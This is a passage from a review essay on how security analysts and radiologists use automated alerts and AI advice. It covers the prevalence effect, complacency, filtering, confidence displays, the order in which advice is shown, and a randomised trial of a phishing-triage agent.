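Only the third measure necessarily involves a change in the analyst. A rested but understaffed team would count as fatigued on the second measure alone, though it would need more staff rather than more breaks. But the third measure uses overall accuracy, so it would miss a tired analyst who had begun closing nearly everything. The survey's evidence that decisions get worse under sustained false alarms comes from what analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues and from practitioners' reports, rather than from measured error rates.

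### Rare harms

People are also more likely to miss harmful cases when such cases are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by slipping 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal screening workflow of a US hospital over nine months. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. The additions raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory.

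The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where prevalence was 1%, and 12% in the laboratory, where it was 50%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

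These rates give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to call a case cancer when cancer was rare. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8. If only their willingness to call cancer had changed, false alarms in the clinic would have fallen to about 10%. With 50 healthy cases, chance could explain the lower d′. So could other differences between the clinic and the laboratory, which the design couldn't rule out.

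A larger body of experiments suggests that low prevalence mainly reduces people's willingness to report a target, rather than their ability to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of cases contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. The criterion for reporting a target was higher at low prevalence by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while the difference in sensitivity (d′) was 0.13 and not significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

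The average may be too large. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare-target conditions had a prevalence of 2–5%, far above the rate of real attacks in many SOC queues. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a phishing experiment in which detection fell only when 99% of emails were harmless. The login experiment may have found no clear drop because real alarms, at 14%, were too common.

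People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they never looked at directly. In a SOC, the equivalent would be closing an alert before searching the log that contains the evidence.

#### Feedback and attempted remedies

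Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "harmless" was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that told participants after every case whether they were right. When harms are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, which strengthens the expectation that the next one will be too. Feedback summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

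Without feedback, the bias can disappear or reverse. According to Caruso and colleagues in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells became more reluctant to report a rare cell when they received feedback, and neither group shifted significantly without it. SOC analysts often never learn whether a closed alert was an attack, so they may be less biased than volunteers in a laboratory. But analysts who already believe that 99% of their alarms are false may not need feedback to expect another false one.

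The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

Attempts to counter the effect have mostly failed or produced more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers found more targets when fake ones were added to a simulated screening task, but in the second experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%.

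This is what signal detection theory predicts if a remedy makes people more willing to raise an alarm but no better at telling real threats from false ones. The trade may still be worthwhile. If one missed attack is as bad as 50 false alarms, the reluctant analyst in the first table should accept 36 more false alarms to catch 18 more attacks. The same kind of trade would be much harder to justify in a screening programme that calls back a fifth of healthy women.

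### Reliable automation and other tasks

Complacency means checking a machine less than its errors warrant because it is usually right. According to Conklin and colleagues, earlier research, notably a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency gets worse when people are busy with other tasks and when the machine's reliability stays constant.

Experience could make checking seem pointless, because on most days it finds no errors. If a machine wrongly closes one alert in 1,000 and an analyst checks 20 closures a day, the analyst will find an error about once every 50 working days, even with perfect checking.

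Reliance is also harder to correct than compliance. An analyst sees false alarms every day and can learn to trust the alarm less. A missed attack may stay hidden for months, so the analyst can go on trusting the detector's silence even when it is unreliable. Analysts' trust may therefore depend more on the errors they can see than on all the errors the machine makes.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared radiologists' readings of mammograms with and without software. Three radiologists first shared the readings of 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. Two of them read each examination, and any that either flagged was discussed. Six weeks later, they read the same examinations with the software's scores and marks. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. They found 16 cancers they had missed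 the first time, but missed 39 they had found.

The radiologists looked for less time, and the share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%. But they wrongly called back fewer healthy women, 14% instead of 33%, so on these figures d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8. Complacency is too simple an explanation. The radiologists may have read faster because they were seeing the images a second time, and they may have missed more cancers partly because the displayed verdict influenced them. They also had no second task, so the experiment can't show whether other work makes checking worse.

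SOC analysts usually have other work. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues describe how two graduate students spent six months inside a corporate SOC, handling alerts themselves. They needed more than ten tools and other resources, and the information needed to close an alert was often spread across several databases. Some analysts belonged to two teams. The students helped build language-model tools for writing log searches and investigating incidents, and analysts said these saved time. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the tools were still in use. The study didn't measure how many attacks or false alarms the analysts misjudged, so it can't show whether the saved time went into better checking.

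### Short reviews

A growing queue gives analysts a reason to spend less time on each alert, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicted. In a SOC this often means running fewer searches. If the evidence of an attack is equally likely to be in any one of ten logs, an analyst who searches eight will find it 80% of the time, and one who searches five will find it 50%. The second analyst may feel just as certain, because both see only harmless records when they miss the evidence.

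The experimental evidence on deadlines is less clear. Caruso and colleagues compared studies with no time limit, limits of 8–12 seconds and limits under six seconds, and found no reliable difference in how far rarity shifted the criterion or d′. They compared only the prevalence effect, so deadlines could still increase misses at every prevalence level. Studies with short limits also tended to use simpler displays, which could have hidden any harm from the time pressure.

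Forcing people to slow down has produced conflicting results. It was one of the six remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets, but Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift towards "harmless". A minimum reading time might help in some tasks, but it would add work to a queue that may already be too long.

Time pressure can cause false alarms too. When the students in Hahn and colleagues' study couldn't write a suitable log search quickly enough, their fallback was to ask the affected user whether the activity was legitimate. Users sometimes took so long to reply that the SOC might have to lock a harmless account.

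### Estimating an analyst's load

If attention varies, a system could in principle send people fewer alerts when they are overloaded. Conklin and colleagues propose this for submarines, where a sailor who helps run the combat systems would also watch a security display covering nearly 1,000 devices. Their design would estimate the sailor's cognitive load, the demand on a person's limited attention and working memory, from data the vessel already records rather than from sensors attached to the sailor.

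Under simple rules, load is high if, for example, the vessel is tracking more than 15 other contacts, has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour, or has a torpedo in the water nearby. A separate estimate of cyber exposure rises when the vessel is communicating with the outside. High load raises the threshold for showing the sailor low-value alerts, and high exposure lowers the threshold for escalation. The software then handles each alert automatically, shows one step of the machine's reasoning, requests a full review, or sends the alert to specialists on shore if communications allow.

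There is no evidence from users for any of this yet, as the paper reports no participants, measured workload or error rates. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that such data predict worse human review, as a hypothesis, and they say the rules need calibration. They used an image generator to make the picture of the security display because images of the real system are not publishable.

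A more basic problem with the design is that the system would hide more alerts when missing one is most dangerous. Conklin and colleagues say that a sailor's load is highest in the same situations in which a real intrusion would do the most damage. They argue that the system would hide only low-value alerts and that high exposure would lower the threshold again. But the software decides which alerts are low-value, and the sailor is there to catch its mistakes. They also warn that attackers could influence alert volume, but later include it in the estimate of the sailor's capacity. An attacker could then trigger harmless alerts to make the software hide more alerts.

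To guard against complacency, the design records every alert handled automatically and periodically requires a person to review some of them. A useful first test would give sailors known cases at high and low estimated load and compare both error rates.

### What filtering does to the analyst

Filtering out easy false alarms should counter the prevalence effect, because it raises the share of real alerts in the queue. If a filter removed 400 of the 495 false alarms in the running example and none of the 90 real alerts, the share of real alerts would rise from 15% to 49%, close to the level in Evans and colleagues' laboratory.

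If the analyst missed 30% of real alerts before filtering and 12% afterwards, as in that study, misses would fall from 27 to about 11. The filter could wrongly close up to 18 real alerts before total misses exceeded 27. This is a best case, because Evans and colleagues compared 1% prevalence with 50%, and raising prevalence from 15% to 49% would probably help less.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran the closest test with working radiologists. In the original screening, radiologists had detected 61% of the cancers and wrongly called back 2% of the healthy women in the sample. When the study's radiologists read without software from a list in which half the women had cancer, those rates rose to 81% and 33%. The study's radiologists had not been told how common cancer was, but the researchers think they gradually noticed and became more willing to call women back.

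But d′ was also lower in the study, at 1.3 compared with 2.4, so willingness wasn't the only change. The original readers could see biopsy histories and any symptoms the women had reported, while the study's readers couldn't. The healthy women were also a random sample, whereas a real filter would have removed the easiest cases and left the women whose images looked most like cancer.

Harder cases can make an analyst look worse even when their ability hasn't changed. Suppose an analyst wrongly confirmed 45 false alarms before filtering, and 41 of them were among the 95 false alarms that the filter leaves in the queue. If the analyst confirms the same 41 after filtering, their false-alarm rate rises from 9% to 43% and d′ falls from 2.6 to 1.5. To find out whether filtering affects ability, a SOC would have to compare performance on the same cases in filtered and unfiltered queues.

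Sorting cases into tiers also creates a queue in which harm is even rarer, such as the low band in the Swedish screening trial. The prevalence effect would lead radiologists to miss a larger share of the cancers in that band, and knowing the score could strengthen the effect. The trial can't show whether this happened, because only one radiologist read each of those examinations.

Filtering might also deprive analysts of practice on ordinary cases. Drawing partly on personal experience, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) suggest in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that seeing many false alarms teaches analysts what normal activity looks like. Analysts repeatedly told Alahmadi and colleagues that judging an alarm depends on knowing the network, which fits this suggestion. But in an earlier security experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who trained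 on alarms of which 52% were real later recognised more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups took the same test, in which 32% of the alarms were real.

The training experiment suggests that new analysts need to see many attacks, but it does not suggest that they can do without ordinary cases. It also does not show how experienced analysts are affected by months of reading only the alerts left after filtering. A study could test this by giving some analysts a filtered queue and others an unfiltered one for several months, then assessing both groups on the same mixture of ordinary and difficult cases.

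## What the analyst is shown, and when

The information an analyst receives with an alert ranges from just the name of the detection rule that fired to a finished report from a language-model agent. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) describe an agent they built for a university SOC. Its reports contain a verdict of benign or malicious, the agent's reasoning, signs of an attack such as suspicious addresses, the search results behind them, and recommended actions. The analyst can accept the report, or give the agent more context and ask it to look again.

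### The parts of a handoff

A verdict alone doesn't tell the analyst how likely an alert is to be an attack. Suppose a machine labels 100 alerts "benign" because each has an 8% chance of being an attack. The label is right 92 times, and an analyst who accepts it every time misses eight attacks. An analyst who saw the 8% and applied the earlier 2% threshold would escalate all 100 alerts. A confidence score can therefore help analysts catch attacks that the machine labels benign, but only if the score is calibrated. If the machine showed 1% for the same alerts, the analyst would have even more reason to close them.

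The agent's reasons for a verdict give the analyst something to check. If the agent calls a login harmless because it came from a familiar device, the analyst can look up whether the device belongs to that user. Reasons that nobody can check may only make a wrong verdict more convincing. They can also repeat evidence the analyst has already weighed.

Raw evidence lets the analyst see what a summary left out. In one case at the university SOC, a computer had contacted a website that a detection rule linked to the remote control of infected machines. The agent looked the site up on VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the site's domain name and none flagged its network address. In its conclusion, the agent called the domain a "confirmed" control server and mentioned the 17 detections, but left out that no scanner had flagged the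 address. The verdict may well have been right, but an analyst would have had to open the attached results to see how mixed the evidence was.

Collecting the evidence automatically also saves time. Two researchers working as entry-level analysts handled eight real tickets, once by hand and once with the agent, and reported an average saving of about 40%. People are faster the second time they see a ticket, so comparing only first attempts is fairer. Those averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the agent, a saving of 37%, though on only four tickets each. These times don't measure how often a person would catch a wrong report.

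#### Confidence displays with simulated analysts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compares three ways of displaying a model's confidence, but its analysts were simulated by fixed rules that escalated or closed alerts according to a model's score. Two detection models scored the alerts, which came from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic.

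| Display | Rule standing in for the analyst | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Escalate at a raw score of 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | Escalate at a raw score of 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence and a recommendation | Escalate at a calibrated score of 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

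The 9.1% threshold comes from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that a display which ties confidence to the consequences of errors greatly reduces missed attacks. Their simulation shows only that a low threshold catches more attacks if analysts follow it perfectly. It can't show whether any display would get a person to adopt that threshold. They also assumed that raw confidence scores make analysts stricter, and chose the 70% rule themselves.

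The third display includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts (calibrated scores between 45% and 55%) even if they fall below the escalation threshold. That threshold is 9.1%, so alerts in this range were already escalated and the rule never changed a decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a plan to test the displays on 25 students and 15 practitioners but leave the test to future work.

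### AI predictions and clinical history in radiology

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on what professionals do with a machine's score. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US healthcare providers.

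In the experiment, radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image, and radiologists saw its estimated probability for each condition, without reasons. They then entered their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

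Comparing a radiologist's readings of the same case with and without AI is informative, but the radiologist may remember the case. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, with 15 patients under each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
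- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the standard for each case was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists. They had seen the clinical history, which may have favoured radiologists who saw it too.

The main analysis covered two findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Agarwal and colleagues scored each reader by the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher rating than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own rating scored 0.88, better than 86% of them, so combining the two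 offered a modest gain.

Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their probabilities moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. Clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average gap between their probabilities and the specialists' standard by 4.0%. This was statistically significant but small, since the average gap was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the history reduced it by less than 0.01.

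Showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't change their average accuracy because the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped in cases where the radiologist had been unsure without them, and did harm where the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Ordinary variation between two readings could produce some of this last pattern, since a radiologist who gave an extreme rating once would tend to give a milder one the next time. This problem doesn't affect the comparison by the AI's confidence.

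#### Two mistakes in using the prediction

A person who used the prediction perfectly could never do worse, on average, for having seen it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

log odds with AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without AI).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the ratio of how often its prediction occurs in cases with the condition to how often it occurs in cases without it. A perfect user would give full weight to both this evidence and their own judgement, counting only what the prediction adds to the evidence already considered. Automation bias means giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own judgement. The radiologists did the opposite. They gave their own judgement roughly full weight and the AI's prediction too little, which the researchers call automation neglect.

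Their other mistake was to treat the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting described earlier, and here working professionals did it. The best-fitting model included both mistakes.

The two mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose an analyst's own evidence puts the chance of an attack at 20%, and a machine gives a score that is four times as common among attacks as among harmless alerts. If the machine used separate evidence, the score should raise the chance to 50%. If it mostly used logs that the analyst has already read, the score might raise the chance to only about 24%.

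| | Machine used separate evidence | Machine used mostly the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% | 24% |
| Analyst ignores overlap, gives the score full weight | 50% | 50% |
| Analyst ignores overlap, gives the score half weight | 33% | 33% |

The analyst in the bottom row makes both mistakes, being too sceptical in one case and too trusting in the other. Training this analyst to trust the machine more would correct the first judgement but worsen the second. A more useful handoff would show which records the machine used, so that the analyst could see what was new.

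Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone is a fairly harmless mistake. The person moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any advice that changes their decision would also have changed the perfect user's. Ignoring overlap is worse because it can lead someone to act when the evidence doesn't justify it. In the example, an analyst who acts at 30% would wrongly escalate the alert in the right-hand column after seeing the score.

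#### Why they would separate person and machine

Hiding an AI's prediction from radiologists may be better if they often misuse it. Agarwal and colleagues compare three ways of handling each case: the AI decides, a radiologist decides without the AI, or a radiologist decides with it. They use the AI's prediction to choose the option that minimises the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, treating the prediction itself as free.

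For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. A radiologist's reading may not be worth its cost when the AI is confident. When the AI is unsure, the reading is worth paying for, but radiologists tend to do better without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist using AI.

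A SOC that followed this approach would use the machine's score to route each alert but would not show the score to the analyst. Analysts who knew the routing rule could still infer that the machine had low confidence in the alerts they received. The approach also relies on closing some alerts automatically, so no one would be in a position to catch the machine's high-confidence errors. That may be acceptable on average for a stable set of chest X-rays, but attackers can look for cases that produce such errors.

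The case for separation also depends on the mistakes being hard to correct. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 example patients with the AI's output, and only 16% later said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so distrust probably doesn't explain the mistakes. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. But the experiment didn't test training aimed at the double counting.

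### Showing reasons to loan evaluators

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on lending in which human evaluators assessing loan applications with an algorithm did better than either did alone. The experiment also used a two-by-two design, varying whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Each evaluator made an independent decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

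Evaluators and the algorithm together made better final decisions than either did alone. According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, this held for both correct approvals and correct denials. Showing the reasons increased the benefit of collaboration when evaluators had rich information, but reduced it when their information was limited. This suggests that reasons help mainly when a person has something to compare them with.

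The same summary describes a related experiment by Lu and Zhang in which people did not improve on the machine when given only extensive information or only machine explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the share of loans that ended in default. Evaluators noticed features of a case that the machine had missed and connected them with those it had highlighted.

Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons overrode it more selectively, but not much more often, Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. The gains came from a relatively small set of cases in which people corrected its errors. They were especially good at this when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another.

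In a SOC, for example, an agent might call an alert harmless while listing a new administrator account and disabled logging among its findings. An analyst who saw only "benign, 97%" would miss this contradiction, which suggests that the verdict may be wrong.

According to Lu, collaboration reduced wrongful rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of loans that later went bad. If the harm is a risky loan, a wrongful rejection is a false alarm, so evaluators improved mainly at catching false alarms. In a SOC, a missed attack is usually the more serious mistake, and this experiment provides weaker evidence that showing reasons would help people catch missed attacks.

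#### What might explain the different results

The most obvious difference is the type of advice. The radiologists saw a probability for each medical condition, while the loan evaluators saw reasons in half of the experimental conditions. A radiologist who disagreed with a figure of 40% couldn't see whether the AI had noticed something new or had misread a shadow. But reasons can't be the whole explanation, since they reduced the benefit for loan evaluators who had limited information.

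All the loan evaluators also committed to a decision before seeing the algorithm's. The 35 radiologists in the third version of the X-ray experiment did much the same, but Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of conditions affected diagnostic quality. Judging first may therefore help in lending but not be enough to make people use advice well.

Information that people have and the AI lacks probably matters too. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used records from a lender to small businesses, where loan officers made the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they gathered and used soft information, which is facts about a borrower that are hard to put into a database. They added less when they were averse to algorithms or mentally tired. The clinical history gave the radiologists some information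 of this kind, and it improved their accuracy but did not make them measurably better at using the AI.

The two experiments also measured success differently. The lending experiment used repayment, while the radiology experiment used agreement with five specialists. In radiology, even an ideal combination of the radiologists' and the AI's evidence would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, so small mistakes in combining the evidence could erase the gain. An experiment that varied the reasons and background information shown to the same radiologists would help separate these explanations.

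### When people correct a wrong score

Neither experiment isolates the effect of knowing that advice comes from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, randomly labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The experts could revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from an objective rating.

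When the score was too harsh, experts ended up 22% further from the right mark if it was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a person's (for example, 6.1 points away instead of 5). The 22% does not measure the share of errors that experts missed. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

This is closer to automation bias than to the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found, so people can give a machine too much weight in one setting and too little in another. The direction of the error also matters. A harsh mark is roughly like a false alarm, because it treats good work as bad, and a lenient mark is roughly like a missed harm. If so, an AI label would make people worse at correcting false alarms but would not affect how well they correct missed harms. The comparison is loose, because a lenient mark for one student does little damage,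 while a security analyst may fear a missed attack far more than a wasted investigation.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to experts seeing the AI as more capable and more responsible for the score when the score was harsh. They randomised the label but not those beliefs, so this explanation is less certain than the 22% difference. If it is right, analysts in a SOC may find a harsh verdict from a machine especially credible and readily confirm "malicious" even when the evidence is weak.

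### Judging before seeing the answer

An analyst who decides before seeing the machine's answer can't copy it. The analyst also has more reason to investigate, because advice that arrives early can make further investigation seem unnecessary.

Suppose an alert has a 50% chance of being an attack, a ten-minute search would settle the matter, and a wrong decision is as bad as losing 50 minutes of work. Without advice, guessing would lose the equivalent of 25 minutes on average, so the analyst searches and is always right. If a machine first shows the analyst a verdict that is right 90% of the time, following it loses only 5 minutes on average, so the analyst skips the search and is wrong in one case in ten. If the verdict were right only 70% of the time, following it would lose 15 minutes on average, so the analyst would search and again make no mistakes.

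The analyst in this example has no automation bias and makes the best use of the available time, but the decisions still get worse as the machine improves. Dell'Acqua makes a similar argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, using a formal model in which people have less incentive to stay attentive as AI quality rises, so a highly accurate algorithm can produce worse combined results than a less accurate one.

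Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that early advice can lower decision quality even for a fully rational person if a case has three possible states, but not if it has only two, such as harmful and harmless. For example, an alert might come from harmless activity, unwanted advertising software or a break-in. A note that points to the advertising software could end a search that would have found the break-in.

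Their reassuring result for two states is of limited use to a SOC because it assumes that people can gather any amount of information, with effort that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Many log searches take about the same time whatever they find. The ten-minute search above is one of them, which is why early advice does harm in that example even with only two states.

#### What experiments have found

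The nearest randomised test concerns credit scores rather than AI. Paravisini and Schoar found that giving credit committees a score increased their effort and their output on loan applications that were hard to evaluate. Output rose almost as much when committees evaluated an application without the score but knew it would become available afterwards. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from expecting the score, perhaps because committee members knew that someone could compare their decision with it.

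The committees had to do more work to achieve the gain. The experiment measured how much they got done, not how many wrong scores they would have corrected. A committee could work harder because it expected a score and still defer to that score when it arrived.

*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* also summarises an unfinished study by Ruan, Song, Zhang and Lu that goes further by hiding the advice from the first decision-maker altogether. In a purchasing department at a Chinese environmental technology company, some recommendations went to the buyers and others only to their managers. Buyers put in less effort when they received the recommendations themselves, and purchasing costs rose. Buyers worked harder when only their managers saw the recommendations. A SOC could try hiding the machine's verdict from tier 1 analysts and showing it to whoever reviews their closures.

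Telling analysts to examine an alert before they see the software's verdict may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues told their mammogram readers to look first, and the software still seemed to influence them. A triage tool could enforce the order by recording the analyst's decision before revealing the verdict. This would also show how often analysts changed their minds, though they could still change a right answer to a wrong one.

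#### The cost in time

Analysts who judge an alert before seeing the machine's decision give up some of the time the machine could save. If the ten analysts in the staffing example spent two more minutes per alert comparing their own decision with the machine's, utilisation would rise from 80% to 93% and the average wait from 2.5 to about 16 minutes.

Withholding only the agent's verdict would slow triage less than withholding its whole report. The agent could still collect the logs, which is probably how it saves much of the time, and the analyst could decide from those before seeing the verdict. The agent's choice of searches would still influence the analyst. If it looked up the wrong address, both might close the alert on the same incomplete evidence, as happened with AIDA. The analyst would therefore need time for at least one search of their own.

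A SOC could also require analysts to judge a random fifth of alerts before seeing the AI's verdict. If this added two minutes to each of those alerts, the average wait would rise only from 2.5 to about 3.4 minutes. The SOC would also get independent human and machine verdicts on the same cases, which it needs to learn how their errors overlap.

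## A randomised trial of handoffs in phishing triage

Many companies ask employees to report phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Each report goes to the SOC as an alert. In most organisations more than 90% of these reports are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), the Microsoft blog post that introduced a language-model agent for sorting them. Two months later, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, where Bono works.

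The agent examines the email's text, links and attachments, then gives a verdict and an explanation. According to Microsoft's documentation, it closes any report it judges to be a false alarm and leaves the rest open for an analyst. Under this form of automatic closure, which Bono calls the resolve-benign rule, nobody acts on an email unless the agent and the analyst both classify it as malicious. An analyst can overrule a closure, but would first have to open a report that the agent has removed from the queue.

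### How the trial worked

Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, one at a time, and could not return to earlier ones. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders had found 11 of the 93 to be malicious. For each email, the analyst could open a folder containing a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of the pages they led to, and attachments that Microsoft had made safe.

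Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) read the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The informed group (56) read the emails that the agent had called malicious first. They saw its verdict on every email and could read its explanation.
- The sorted-only group (59) read the emails in the same order as the informed group, but with no mention of AI.

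The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for analysts to catch. To create a missed harm, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the agent's explanation for a genuine one. Each queue had one planted missed harm, one planted false alarm, and 23 correctly classified emails, of which four were malicious and 19 harmless. This mix gave the agent 80% recall and 80% precision, close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. In the instructions, Bono told the informed group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

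Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Their pay depended on their rank for accuracy multiplied by their rank for speed. The top tenth received $85, and anyone below the top 30% who made an honest attempt received $35.

This scheme made copying the agent attractive. An analyst who accepted every verdict would have scored 35 points out of 40 in almost no time, while the published error rates imply an average of about 29 points in the control group and 33 in the informed group. The scheme also set a fairly high threshold for calling an email malicious. With its four-to-one weighting, doing so raised the expected score only if the chance of harm was above 20%, and the informed group knew that an email with a "not malicious" verdict had about a 5% chance of being harmful. Under the earlier 2% threshold, that chance would be enough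 to act on.

### Finding attacks faster

The main result is that informed analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. No analyst worked under the resolve-benign rule, because the informed group read all 25 emails. Bono calculated the rule's effect afterwards by combining the informed group's answers on the emails the agent had labelled malicious with the agent's labels for the rest.

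| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control | Share of gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The 6.5 in the top row is based on an agent that never makes a mistake. The agent made no mistakes on the sample, but an agent with a recall of 80% would still recognise all 11 malicious emails about one time in 12.

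Bono applied the same calculation to the sorted-only group to separate the effect of filtering from that of the verdicts and explanations. Filtering produced about 83% of the gain. Much of this is arithmetic, because if 11.8% of reports are malicious, a perfect filter raises the number of malicious emails in every 100 that an analyst reads from about 12 to 100, a factor of 8.5. The measured gain was smaller because informed analysts spent longer on each malicious email. Without automatic closure, the informed group finished the full queue only 11% faster than the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

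Bono's measure of productivity under the rule also leaves out the attacks that the agent closes:

malicious emails found per minute = (agent's precision × share of its correct flags that analysts confirm) / minutes per flagged email.

The formula does not include the agent's recall. An agent that found only 40% of attacks would get the same score as one that found 80%, if its precision were the same and analysts treated its flags the same way. A SOC that used this measure to choose between agents could therefore choose one that closes most attacks without an analyst reading them.

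#### The accuracy figures

Bono also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, again assuming the agent makes no mistakes. Accuracy here is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Most of the rise came from precision, which went from 42% to 100%. The 100% follows from the assumptions, because analysts who see only emails flagged by a perfect agent never see a harmless email they could mistakenly call malicious.

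The control group was also a weak baseline. Its analysts called about a third of the harmless emails malicious, perhaps because they had only a fixed folder of files. In a working SOC they could have searched the company's logs or asked the employee about the sender. If analysts with those resources raise fewer false alarms, the agent would improve precision by less than in the trial.

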